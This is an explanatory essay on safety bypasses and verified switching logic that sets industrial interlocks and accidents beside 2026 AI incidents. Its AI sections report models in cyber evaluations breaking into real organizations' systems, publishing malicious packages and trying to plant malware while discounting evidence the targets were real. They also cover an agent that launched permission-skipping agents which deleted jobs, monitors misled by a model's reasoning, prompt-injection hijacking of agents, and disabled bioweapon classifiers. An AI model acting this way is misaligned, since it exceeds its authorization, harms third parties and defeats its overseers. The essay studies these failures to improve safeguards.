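Four months earlier, some users of OpenAI's Codex had found that a different model was answering them. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a Hacker News discussion, one subscriber wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex had suddenly become much slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found an entry from February 12 that listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had completed the request. According to a later comment, the problem returned even though the account had passed OpenAI's verification for cybersecurity work.

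The log entry is good evidence that a switch happened, but it does not show why. OpenAI's router for suspected hacking requests is the likely explanation, since it used GPT-5.2 as its fallback. A user report cannot show how many people were affected, but this one does show that the data OpenAI sent to the user's computer already included the name of the answering model. Codex could have displayed it with little extra work.

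### Evaluators who tested two models at once

Even a visible switch can be easy to miss when software reads the answers. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded each fallback from Fable 5 in a separate log event rather than in the answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that professional evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done which task.

Counting a fallback model's answers could change a model's score considerably. In Vals AI's tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 scored 56% and dropped from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore correctly answered more than a third of the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers many other subjects, the two methods differed by only about 0.2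 percentage points.

In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Opus 4.8 sometimes took over from Fable 5 partway through, so both models contributed to the same result. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. Opus 4.8 is the weaker model, but that may not explain the whole difference, because the flagged tasks were mostly about science and may have been harder or easier than the rest.

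Both ways of scoring are valid, as long as the publisher does not present one as the other. A score that includes the fallback measures what customers will get, while a score without it comes closer to measuring Fable 5 itself.

In a safety test, the same mistake could be dangerous. Suppose an evaluator asks Fable 5 for 100 pieces of hazardous biological advice, the classifiers send 95 of the requests to Opus, and none of the 100 answers is useful to an attacker. This is encouraging evidence about the service as a whole, but only five of the answers came from Fable 5, so it is weak evidence of what that model would reveal if the classifiers failed. To prevent this confusion, a service can label every answer with the name of the model that wrote it, in a form that software can read. If the model changes partway through, the label should show where.

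## Bypasses, exemptions and test settings

A bypass is a deliberate command or setting that disables a safeguard, for example so that evaluators can measure a model without it. Industrial plants have used bypasses for decades and have fairly strict rules for them. AI companies use them too, and in 2026 Anthropic disclosed several that had gone wrong.

### Why plants need bypasses

Some safeguards would stop the equipment they protect from ever starting. For example, a low-flow interlock shuts down a pump when too little liquid passes through it, because a pump that runs dry can overheat. At start-up there is no flow yet, so the interlock would stop the pump every time. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, guidance from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, lists such a start-up among the activities that may need a temporary bypass. Technicians also bypass a sensor while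 they replace it, or disconnect a trip from its valve to test the trip without stopping the plant.

Engineers have long considered start-ups and shutdowns the most dangerous periods in a process plant. Control Engineering's *When should you bypass your safety system?* points out that plants also suspend safety systems during these periods and rely on written procedures and operators' judgment.

A short bypass can therefore reduce protection more than its length suggests. Suppose an emergency trip fails on 1 demand in 100, and the plant bypasses it for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours. If demands are equally likely at all times, the trip is bypassed or fails on about 2% of them. If demands are ten times as likely during those 88 hours, about 9% of them fall within the bypass, and the trip is unavailable on about 10% of demands, ten times the rate without the bypass.

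### How the standards limit a bypass

US nuclear regulations incorporate the standard IEEE 603-1991, according to the NRC's *Acceptance Criteria and Guidelines for Instrumentation and Control Systems Important to Safety*. The standard has separate rules for operating bypasses, which a plant needs to move between operating states, and maintenance bypasses, which cover equipment under repair or test.

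An operating bypass has permissive conditions, under which the plant can do without the safeguard. IEEE 603 requires the safety system itself to enforce them. If the conditions do not hold, the system must either prevent the bypass from being turned on or start the protective action. If they stop holding while the bypass is on, the system must remove the bypass, return the plant to a state where the bypass is permissible, or start the protective action.

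Many Westinghouse reactors have a bypass of this kind. One trip shuts the reactor down if its power passes about 25% of full power. This guards against a runaway increase during start-up, but the plant could not reach full power with the trip active. Operators may block the trip only when at least two of four detectors show power above about 10%. If three of the four later show less than that, the system restores the trip automatically.

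IEEE 603 requires a safety system to remain able to do its job while equipment is bypassed for maintenance. If a trip needs two of four channels to detect danger, it can still work with one channel bypassed, using two of the remaining three. Where there are only two channels, the plant may take one out of service only so briefly that overall availability barely suffers. The control room must also show continuously whenever part of a safety system is out of service. The NRC has a guide on these displays, and its staff found no issues with the current version, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review*.

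Chemical plants vary more in how they end an override. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, notes in its definition of an override that reinstatement may be manual or automatic. Manual reinstatement works only if somebody remembers it, often at the end of a long start-up. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, from the chemical engineers' center for process safety (CCPS), advises plants to choose safeguards that do not need bypassing for start-up. Where that is impossible, it recommends automating the bypass, with permissive conditions and a timer that returns the interlock to full operation.

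Together, these rules give

bypass on = *r* ∧ *P*(*x*) ∧ (*t* < *T*)

where *r* is the operator's request, *P*(*x*) is the permissive condition applied to the latest inputs, *t* is how long the bypass has been on and *T* is the time limit. The request should lapse as soon as one of the other two conditions fails. Otherwise the bypass could come back unannounced when *P*(*x*) becomes true again.

Some bypasses have to last for days, for instance while a plant waits for a spare part. Instrumentation Tools, an engineering website, cites a clause on such cases from IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety systems. The plant may keep running with a safety device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. If the overfill trip on a tank is out of service, for example, a worker might watch the level and close a valve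 by hand.

Each limit leaves a gap of its own:

| Limit | Example | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive condition | The pump's bypass works only during start-up | A faulty signal can keep the condition true |
| Timer | The interlock returns after 30 seconds | Staff may set it far too long to avoid nuisance trips |
| Alarm or display | A light stays on during the bypass | People get used to a light that is often on |
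| Compensating measure | A worker watches the tank level | The worker may be slower and less reliable than the trip |

A worker covering for a bypassed trip can be much less reliable than the trip itself. If the trip misses 1 demand in 100 and the worker misses 1 in 10, the plant will miss demands ten times as often until the trip is back in service. That may be acceptable for an afternoon but not for a year.

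### Bayer CropScience

On August 28, 2008, a pressure vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, and killed two workers. In its 2011 report, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) traced the explosion to a runaway reaction during the restart of a unit that made methomyl, an insecticide. During a long outage, the company had replaced the vessel and installed a new control system.

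The vessel, known as the residue treater, broke down leftover methomyl in liquid waste so that the plant could burn the waste as fuel. Methomyl gives off heat as it decomposes, so the written procedure required operators to heat clean solvent in the vessel before they added any waste. The methomyl would then break down gradually as it entered. An interlock kept the feed valve closed until the contents were hot enough.

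On the night of the accident, operators had bypassed the interlock, and the waste went into a vessel that nobody had filled with solvent or heated, so methomyl built up instead of breaking down. When the contents became hot enough, a large amount decomposed at once, and the pressure rose faster than the emergency vent could relieve it. The vessel stood about 80 feet from a tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, but the tank did not leak.

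Staff were used to bypassing the interlock because the heater had long been too weak to reach the required temperature. They opened the feed early and let the reaction supply the missing heat, which worked as long as the vessel contained warm solvent. But the bypass turned off the whole interlock, so it also removed the only automatic check that could have stopped the feed to a cold vessel. If engineers had analyzed the workaround, they could have replaced it with a lower temperature limit and a check that solvent was present. A stronger heater would have been better still, because nobody would have needed the bypass.

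The CSB also found that Bayer had not reviewed the unit properly before the restart or trained the operators well enough on the new control system. Both failings made the bypass more dangerous, because operators have to notice for themselves the conditions a bypassed interlock would have detected.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

The operators at Bayer violated the written procedure by turning off a safeguard, whereas Uber's engineers had built the bypass into the design. On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

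The car was a Volvo that came with its own automatic emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's computer was driving. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

Uber's own software could brake, but it had a feature called action suppression. When the software detected an emergency, it held back hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human driver took over. Uber had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds:

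| Time before impact | Uber's software |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detects Herzberg, then keeps changing its classification of her and fails to predict that she will cross the car's path |
| 1.2 s | Recognizes that a collision is imminent and begins the one-second delay |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alarm and begins to slow the car gently |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 39 mph |

The gentle slowing was also deliberate. After the delay, the software braked hard only if that could still avoid the collision completely, not just to reduce the impact. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 m/s² after a 0.2-second lag would slow a car traveling at 19 m/s (about 43 mph), 22 m from a pedestrian, to about 23 mph by the time it hit her.

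The driver was supposed to compensate for both missing safeguards, but she was watching a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and criticized Uber for weak oversight of its drivers. The design also made her job harder. The delay was partly meant to give her time to take over, but the alarm sounded only when the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, which was too late for even an attentive driver to respond.

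Volvo simulated the crash with its emergency braking on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber later arranged for Volvo's braking to stay on during computer driving and removed the one-second delay. The conflict between the two systems was therefore solvable, and bypassing Volvo's braking had just been easier than solving it.

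### Anthropic's contractor traffic

In a language-model service, a bypass is often a flag, a setting attached to a request that changes how the software handles it. Anthropic had a flag for internal use that turned off the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. The flag was also on for contractors who talk to Anthropic's models and rate the answers.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025, when the company first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report.

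The flag also stopped the logging. When a contractor's request would have set off a classifier, the system neither recorded it nor sent it for review. Reviewers saw what they would have seen if nobody had asked anything dangerous, so the failure stayed latent for eleven months. The missing safeguard and the missing logs had a shared cause, since one setting disabled both the classifier and the records that would have shown it was off.

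Anthropic's report on its safeguards for this class of model lists several layers besides the real-time classifiers, including offline monitoring and access controls. For the contractors, the access control was screening by the vendors that employed them. The Risk Report says many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it considers.

A rule like the one in IEEE 603 would probably have prevented the gap. The natural permissive condition for an internal-use flag is that the sender works for Anthropic. If the service had checked this for every request, the flag would not have affected contractor traffic. An expiry date would also have helped, because someone would have had to justify renewing the exemption.

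Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent through the platforms during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately ask for dangerous help to find weaknesses, and 62 came from other sources. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have both good and bad uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

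This is fairly good evidence about ordinary contractors, but much weaker evidence about red-teamers. The Risk Report acknowledges in a footnote that before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have found work at a vendor, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. That person's questions would have looked like part of the job. The figures imply that there were 378 red-teaming transcripts and that staff read about 30 of them (8%). If ten of the 378 had been real attempts to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time.

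Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security researcher's commentary, the company believes that meaningful help with a biological weapon takes repeated exchanges over weeks. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this general claim, arguing that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two points that a single conversation could resolve. He still accepts Anthropic's overall rating of low biological risk for now.

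Anthropic also corrected its previous Risk Report, from February 2026, which had rated this risk as very low while the gap was open. It now rates the February risk as low and admits that it had not considered the feedback platforms as a place where harm could arise. It concludes that there is an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That inference is sound, because the formal risk assessment missed the gap when nobody thought to look there, and a list of known gaps is therefore poor evidence that no others exist.

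In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw in the same platforms to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use the models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to the powerful Mythos Preview model without the classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and according to The Next Web, nobody took model weights or customer data.

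### Exempt customers and exempt agents

Other exemptions are set by policy. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers. Mythos 5 went only to invited organizations, many of which needed it for defensive security work. In effect, Anthropic used the customer's identity to decide when the more permissive rules apply. This is reasonable as long as only the exempt customer has the access, but a stolen key or a hijacked agent can give it to someone else.

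The Risk Report considers an agent that is exempt from the biological classifiers and has broad internet access. An attacker could try to hijack it through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic thinks it extremely unlikely that an attacker would get serious help with a weapon this way. One reason it gives is that anyone who could reliably hijack agents would have a strong financial reason to use them for free computing, yet as far as Anthropic knows, nobody has managed this on a significant scale.

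The argument has some merit, but it applies better to people stealing free computing than to attackers with a specific question. Free computing is worth stealing only in bulk, while such an attacker might need to hijack just one agent. The argument therefore depends heavily on the disputed claim that short conversations are of little use.

### Safety tests with the safeguards off

Testers have good reason to turn safeguards off, because a classifier that blocks attack code would hide how well a model can write it. Developers need to know this before they decide which safeguards to build. While the safeguards are off, something else has to contain the danger, as with the tank's overfill trip. For hacking tests, this is usually a sandbox, a closed environment with no internet connection.

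On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of such an environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. These models did not have to break out, because the connection was open:

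| Layer | Setting during the tests |
|---|---|
| Classifiers and monitoring against misuse | Off on purpose |
| Internet connection | Open by mistake |
| Statement in the prompt | "No internet access", which was false |
| Limits in the prompt on where to search | None |
| Review of the test logs | Mostly afterwards, on a sample |

The models still had their safety training. Their task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open without either company knowing.

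Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions.

In a follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether the three incidents were the only ones. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth, from January 2026, which its original search had missed. It also judged the models more harshly than the July account had, because they had dismissed considerable evidence that the systems were real.

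Anthropic had deliberately turned off Fable 5's hacking classifiers, which would have blocked the three main incidents, according to the assessment. Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Either layer would probably have been enough. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the environment.

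In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately removed both layers, running one challenge 122 times with the models' normal safeguards off and internet access on. According to ai.rud.is, ten runs led to 19 autonomous actions against real targets, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious was an attempt to add malware to an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix. No misconfiguration was involved, so sealing the sandbox correctly does not fully solve the problem for tests that need the internet.

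### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and has since resumed them under new rules. Several of these resemble the limits on industrial bypasses:

| Industrial rule | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|
| Check the permissive condition | Verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed |
| Start the protective action if the condition fails | A live classifier blocks attempts to escape or unexpected internet access, ends the task and alerts a person |
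| Prevent an unauthorized bypass | New controls, still under construction in August, to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards |

Checking the sandbox before each test would not be enough by itself. IEEE 603 requires the permissive condition to hold for as long as the bypass is on, and a sandbox can fail partway through a 30-hour test. The live classifier covers the time after the check. It also has little effect on the measurement, because it responds when a model leaves the test environment, not when the model writes attack code inside it. Developers can therefore keep it on during tests that require them to turn other safeguards off.

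The classifier still has to identify the behavior correctly. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch behavior like that in the incidents. But some new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as a simulation. A firewall that simply blocks outside connections is a better first layer because it doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

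Test partners must also make sure that a challenge has a solution, because models tend to look elsewhere when a target is offline. Before testing begins, the partners have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision, ideally inside another sandbox. Prompts must now state which systems are in scope and give boundaries as instructions. If someone leaves a connection open, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies, but the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may lead the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

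### Old settings that become active again

A setting can also take effect after its owners have stopped using it. On July 8, 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. In an apology a few days later, xAI said that a change to code upstream of the chatbot had added old instructions to its prompt. Grok was instructed not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, this led Grok to ignore its core values in some cases to be engaging. The old instructions were active for about 16 hours.

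The old instructions had much the same effect as a bypass, although nobody had meant to turn off a safeguard. The underlying model had not changed, so a test of the model alone would not have revealed the problem. xAI's account may be incomplete. Days earlier, the company had added a line to Grok's published instructions that encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and it removed that line on July 8.

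ai.rud.is describes a similar problem at Anthropic. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Instructions left over from earlier work caused the agent to start further agents with a setting that skips permission checks. The employee's use of AI was exempt from logging and automated monitoring, and so were the new agents. People discovered the problem when one of the new agents deleted a large number of other jobs.

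Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks. Deleting old instructions is more reliable than leaving them unused, because a later code change cannot reactivate deleted instructions. xAI removed the old code after the Grok incident.

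## Proving the switching logic correct before use

Several of the failures described so far needed an unlucky sequence of events, such as a quick edit on the Therac-25 or two spikes 1.2 seconds apart on Qantas 72. Testers rarely hit on such a sequence by chance. A proof can cover every sequence, provided that engineers first write down exactly what must always be true. For a rule-switching layer, the main property is that every safeguard the situation requires is active:

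*Req*(*x*) ⊆ *A*(*m*) for every reachable (*m*, *x*)

Here *m* is the mode and *x* is the latest inputs. *A*(*m*) is the set of safeguards active in that mode, and *Req*(*x*) is the set the situation requires. A state is reachable if some sequence of events leads to it from the start.

This property rules out only missed activations. A layer that kept every safeguard on all the time would satisfy it, even if that meant raising an aircraft's ground spoilers in flight. Safeguards that can do harm need a second property, that none of them is active when it would be dangerous.

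### A pump with two modes and one bypass

Suppose a pump has a start-up mode and a running mode. A low-flow trip must be active whenever the pump is running, and a bypass turns the trip off during start-up. The software refuses to turn the bypass on while the pump is running. The table shows what each event does:

| Event | From start-up, bypass off | From start-up, bypass on | From running, bypass off |
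|---|---|---|---|
| Operator turns bypass on | Start-up, bypass on | No change | Refused |
| Operator turns bypass off | No change | Start-up, bypass off | No change |
| Flow becomes normal | Running, bypass off | **Running, bypass on** | No change |
| Pump stops | No change | No change | Start-up, bypass off |

The refusal does not guarantee that the trip is active while the pump runs. If the operator turns the bypass on during start-up and the flow then becomes normal, the pump runs without its trip.

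Engineers can fix this by making the bypass turn off whenever the pump changes to running mode. After that, no event leads from any of the three permitted states to the forbidden one. Since the pump starts in a permitted state, no sequence of events can bring it to the forbidden one.

That proof assumes events arrive one at a time. Suppose the operator turns on the bypass in the same control cycle that the flow becomes normal. The software might approve the request because the pump is still in start-up, then change the mode and clear the bypass, and only then carry out the request. The pump would again run without its trip.

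### Model checking

A model checker is a program that does this kind of search automatically. Engineers give it a model of the system and a property to check, and it examines every reachable state. If the property fails in any of them, the program prints a counterexample, a sequence of events that leads to the violation. Many model checkers would accept the pump's property written as AG(running → trip active), where AG means "in every reachable state".

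*Software Model Checking Takes Off* (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010) gives the example of a microwave oven that must never cook with its door open. The model of the oven has about 9.8 million reachable states, mostly because of two timer values that run from 0 to 639. Within seconds, the checker found a case in which someone opens the door and the oven keeps cooking. Two rules applied at that moment, one to count down the timer and one to suspend cooking, and the countdown had priority. Swapping the priorities fixed the fault.

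A much larger test used the mode logic of a flight guidance system, which calculates how an aircraft should pitch and roll to follow its planned path. In *Proving the Shalls*, Miller, Tribble and colleagues built a model with 41 inputs, 16 connected state machines and 29 outputs. Its size and complexity were typical of a real system, but it did not describe an actual product. They translated all 281 written requirements into properties, which the checker could verify in less than an hour on an ordinary computer of the early 2000s.

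Tracking exact values would have made the search too large, so the team replaced each numeric comparison, such as whether the aircraft was above a certain altitude, with a yes-or-no input that could change at any time. The simplified model can do some things a real aircraft cannot, so the search can raise false alarms, but it does not miss violations of a property like the pump's.

The checker found errors that simulation had missed. In some sequences, two modes were active at once, or none was active when one had to be. One class of errors came from inputs that changed in the same step, as in the pump example. A pilot might press a switch just as the system picked up a navigation signal, and some of these combinations put the model in an unsafe state. The team ranked the events by priority, with up to eleven levels, and ran the checks again. Miller and colleagues write that they could never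 have convinced themselves the result was safe without formal verification.

Some of the errors were in the requirements. One requirement was that pressing the heading switch selects heading mode, which was false if a more urgent event arrived at the same time or if the backup half of the system received the signal.

*Software Model Checking Takes Off* reports two further uses in industry. Engineers checked 563 properties of software that determines what each cockpit display shows, and found and corrected 98 errors in early versions. In a drone's flight control software, one team found 12 errors by model checking, while another team found none by testing.

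The drone comparison is weaker than it looks. The testers spent less than half as much time and did not run a full test program. Three of the 12 errors were requirements that the programmers had not implemented yet, and none was rated severe enough to affect flight safety. But many of the errors involved nearly simultaneous events or combinations of failures, which tests are particularly likely to miss.

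A model checker checks only the properties it is given, and there is no accepted way to tell whether a list of properties is complete. Its results apply only to the model, so engineers still have to show that the installed software behaves the same way.

### Comparing the system with what the pilot believes

A layer can satisfy every safety property and still confuse its operators. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, looks for this confusion by modeling the pilot's beliefs as a second state machine. A model checker runs both machines through every sequence of events and reports any point where they differ.

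His example comes from a NASA simulator study of the DC-9 and MD-88. A crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude and armed a function called altitude capture, which should have leveled the aircraft off. As the aircraft approached 5,000 feet, the autopilot began the level-off and disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This canceled the level-off, and because capture was no longer armed, the aircraft kept climbing. It passed 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute and leveled off at about 5,500 feet after the captain intervened.

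Rushby's pilot has a simple belief: once armed, capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot turns it off. The two machines agree if

pilot expects capture ⇔ (capture is armed or the autopilot is leveling off)

The checker found the captain's sequence in about a quarter of a second. It then found new problems in the repaired designs:

| Design | Sequence | Disagreement |
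|---|---|---|
| Original | Arm capture, get close to the altitude, select a climb rate | The pilot expects to level off, but the aircraft keeps climbing |
| Capture stays armed until the autopilot begins to hold an altitude | Arm capture, select altitude hold early | The pilot believes capture is still armed, but it is off |
| Selecting altitude hold no longer disarms capture | Arm capture, get close to the altitude, press the capture button again | The pilot believes capture is off, but the aircraft still levels off |

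Two researchers who had examined the logic by hand proposed the first repair, but they had not reported the problem that repair introduced. Rushby fixed the last problem by making the capture button do nothing during the level-off. The checker then found no disagreement in any of the seven reachable states.

That final result is less reassuring than it sounds. Rushby changed the pilot's machine along with the autopilot, so the check assumes the pilot knows the button does nothing at that moment. Miller and colleagues consider ignored inputs a possible source of mode confusion and searched their own model for them. They found that a switch for the guidance display had no effect if the display was on and the aircraft was flying too fast.

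Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that could reverse the pilot's belief at any time. When the model included a light showing whether capture was armed, the pilot's belief was correct after every action, as long as the pilot checked the light first. The eye-tracking experiments suggest that real pilots might not always check it.

The method depends on a guess about what pilots believe, and it does not cover problems such as an overloaded pilot who has no time to think. It can still find confusing designs with little effort, before anyone builds a simulator. Rushby suggests using it to compare a training manual with the actual system, or the beliefs of an A320 pilot with the behavior of an A340.

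### Proofs about moving systems

A car's speed and position can take infinitely many values, so a checker cannot examine them one by one. Reachability analysis instead calculates the set of all states the system could enter within a given time, like the set used in the Simplex switching condition. If the set includes no unsafe state, the system is safe for that time.

The calculated set of reachable states is usually larger than the true one, which is one reason provably safe rules switch too early. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) reduces this problem by combining calculations made in advance with others made while the system runs. For a pendulum balanced upright, the region the method could prove recoverable was more than twice as large as with an earlier approach. The calculation also ran on small embedded processors.

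Another method, the barrier certificate, avoids calculating the system's path. Engineers look for a function *B* that is zero or negative in the states where the fallback takes over and positive in every unsafe state. They then prove that *B* cannot rise above zero while the fallback is in control. Take a car at speed *v* and distance *d* from an obstacle, with a fallback that brakes at 5 m/s². A suitable function is

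*B* = *v*²/10 − *d*

If the car hits the obstacle while moving, *d* is zero and *B* is positive. During braking, the two terms of *B* shrink at the same rate, so *B* stays constant. So a car that begins to brake with *B* at or below zero cannot hit the obstacle. For a car at 20 m/s, *B* is −8 at the 48 m threshold worked out earlier, and it rises to zero by the latest moment the brakes take effect. If rain weakens the brakes, *B* rises during braking and the proof no longer holds.

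Engineers can also use a theorem prover, a program that checks each logical step of a proof. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, used one at NASA to reduce the safety of a Simplex design to three statements:

1. The system starts in a safe state, and either the switching condition permits the advanced controller or the fallback can keep the system safe.
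2. The system stays safe under the advanced controller until the next check, and if the check then fails, the fallback can still take over safely.
3. Once the fallback takes over from such a state, it keeps the system safe.

The advanced controller can be a neural network, because the proof uses only the controller's limits, such as the greatest acceleration it can command. In one example, a vehicle starts at rest and must stop before a wall. Trying to prove this showed that the time between checks needed an upper limit. If the vehicle has 80 m and can accelerate and brake at 5 m/s², the example's formula gives a limit of 4 seconds. After 4 seconds at full acceleration, the vehicle is halfway to the wall and needs the other half to stop.

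*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a follow-up by Slagel, White and colleagues, applies the method to drones and adds a rule for switching back. The fallback can return control only if the condition that permits the advanced controller already holds.

### Checking the fallback while the system runs

All these proofs need a fallback that engineers can analyze in advance, and such analysis may be impossible if the fallback is itself a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids this requirement by checking each of the fallback's plans before the system relies on it.

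At every step, the advanced controller proposes one command and the fallback controller extends it into a complete plan. A car's plan might be to continue for one more step, then pull over and stop. The decision module simulates the plan and accepts it only if the system would stay safe forever, for example because the plan ends with the car safely parked. It then carries out the first command and stores the rest of the plan. If it rejects the next plan, or the check takes too long, it follows the stored one. The system therefore always has a safe plan, even if both controllers are faulty.

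The proof assumes that the decision module works correctly, that its model of the system is accurate, and that the system starts with a safe plan. Under these assumptions, a faulty fallback cannot cause an accident, but it can make the system resort to stored plans more often.

In one simulation, three F-16s flew toward each other while neural networks steered to keep them apart. The networks alone let two aircraft come within 175 feet of each other. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft, it was 1,500.5 feet. The margin can be this small in a simulation because the decision module can predict exactly how the aircraft will move. The delivery robot that strayed more than 11 m from its path shows how much a real machine can differ from its model. Real aircraft would therefore need a larger required separation or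 a check that allows for prediction errors.

The check also has to be fast. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If the work grows in proportion to the number of aircraft, the system can simulate only about seven seconds of flight for 15 aircraft in the two seconds between decisions. Faster code would help, but a complicated system may still spend much of its time on stored plans.

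### Replacing the controller behind a proven gate

Developers replace AI models often, so they want a safety proof that does not depend on which model is in use. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ask when such a proof is possible for a gate that either admits each action a controller proposes or switches to a proven fallback.

A gate that tests each proposal separately can fail if the controller can retry after a rejection. Suppose the gate wrongly admits 5% of unsafe actions, and the controller keeps proposing different unsafe actions until one passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe action gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, after ten tries and 92% after fifty. Switching to a controller that retries more often would therefore make the system more dangerous, even if the gate stayed the same.

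Wan and colleagues solve this by having the gate compute a set of permitted actions independently of the controller's proposals. The proof must then limit the chance that this set contains any unsafe action. If it contains none, no number of retries can get an unsafe action through. They prove that limiting this chance is both necessary and sufficient for a limit on wrongly admitted actions that holds for every possible controller.

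This gives a limit on accidents only if the fallback is also safe and the controller cannot bypass the gate. Wan and colleagues give the example of a gate that skips its check when the controller reports high confidence. A faulty controller could bypass that gate by always reporting high confidence.

The gate also needs enough information to tell safe situations from dangerous ones. Suppose an action is safe in one state and unsafe in another. The paper proves that

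α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α limits the gate's risk of permitting an unsafe action in the dangerous state, β is the chance that it refuses the action in the safe state, and δ measures how well its readings distinguish the two states, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely.

For example, if a sensor fault makes an aircraft's readings the same in the air as on the runway, δ is 0. Any gate that permits the ground spoilers on 95% of such landings, whatever rule it uses, must also permit them 95% of the time in the air. The gate can keep the aircraft safe by permitting only actions that are safe in both situations, but that rules out the spoilers.

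The results apply to a single gate that controls every action. A system with several gates on separate channels needs a new analysis.

### Finding unsafe commands with STPA

A proof is only as good as the properties engineers think of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by Nancy Leveson, one of the two investigators of the Therac-25, helps them find hazards that can arise even when every part works as designed. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback comes back. For each command, they ask how it could be unsafe:

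| Unsafe command | Example with ground spoilers |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The aircraft has landed, but the spoilers stay flat |
| Given when dangerous | The spoilers rise in flight |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The spoilers rise long after touchdown |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The spoilers stay up after the pilot abandons the landing |

Finally, the analysts look for reasons why each unsafe command could occur. They might find, for example, that the spoilers could rise too late without any part failing if the aircraft lands on one wheel in a crosswind, as at Warsaw.

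A model checker would not find the A320 problem if the property it checked only repeated the written rule, because the software followed that rule correctly and the rule was unsuitable for the landing. But people doing System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) may not think of every scenario, and they would have trouble working through every order in which 41 inputs could change. The two methods work best together, with STPA supplying properties and the model checker looking for input sequences that violate them.

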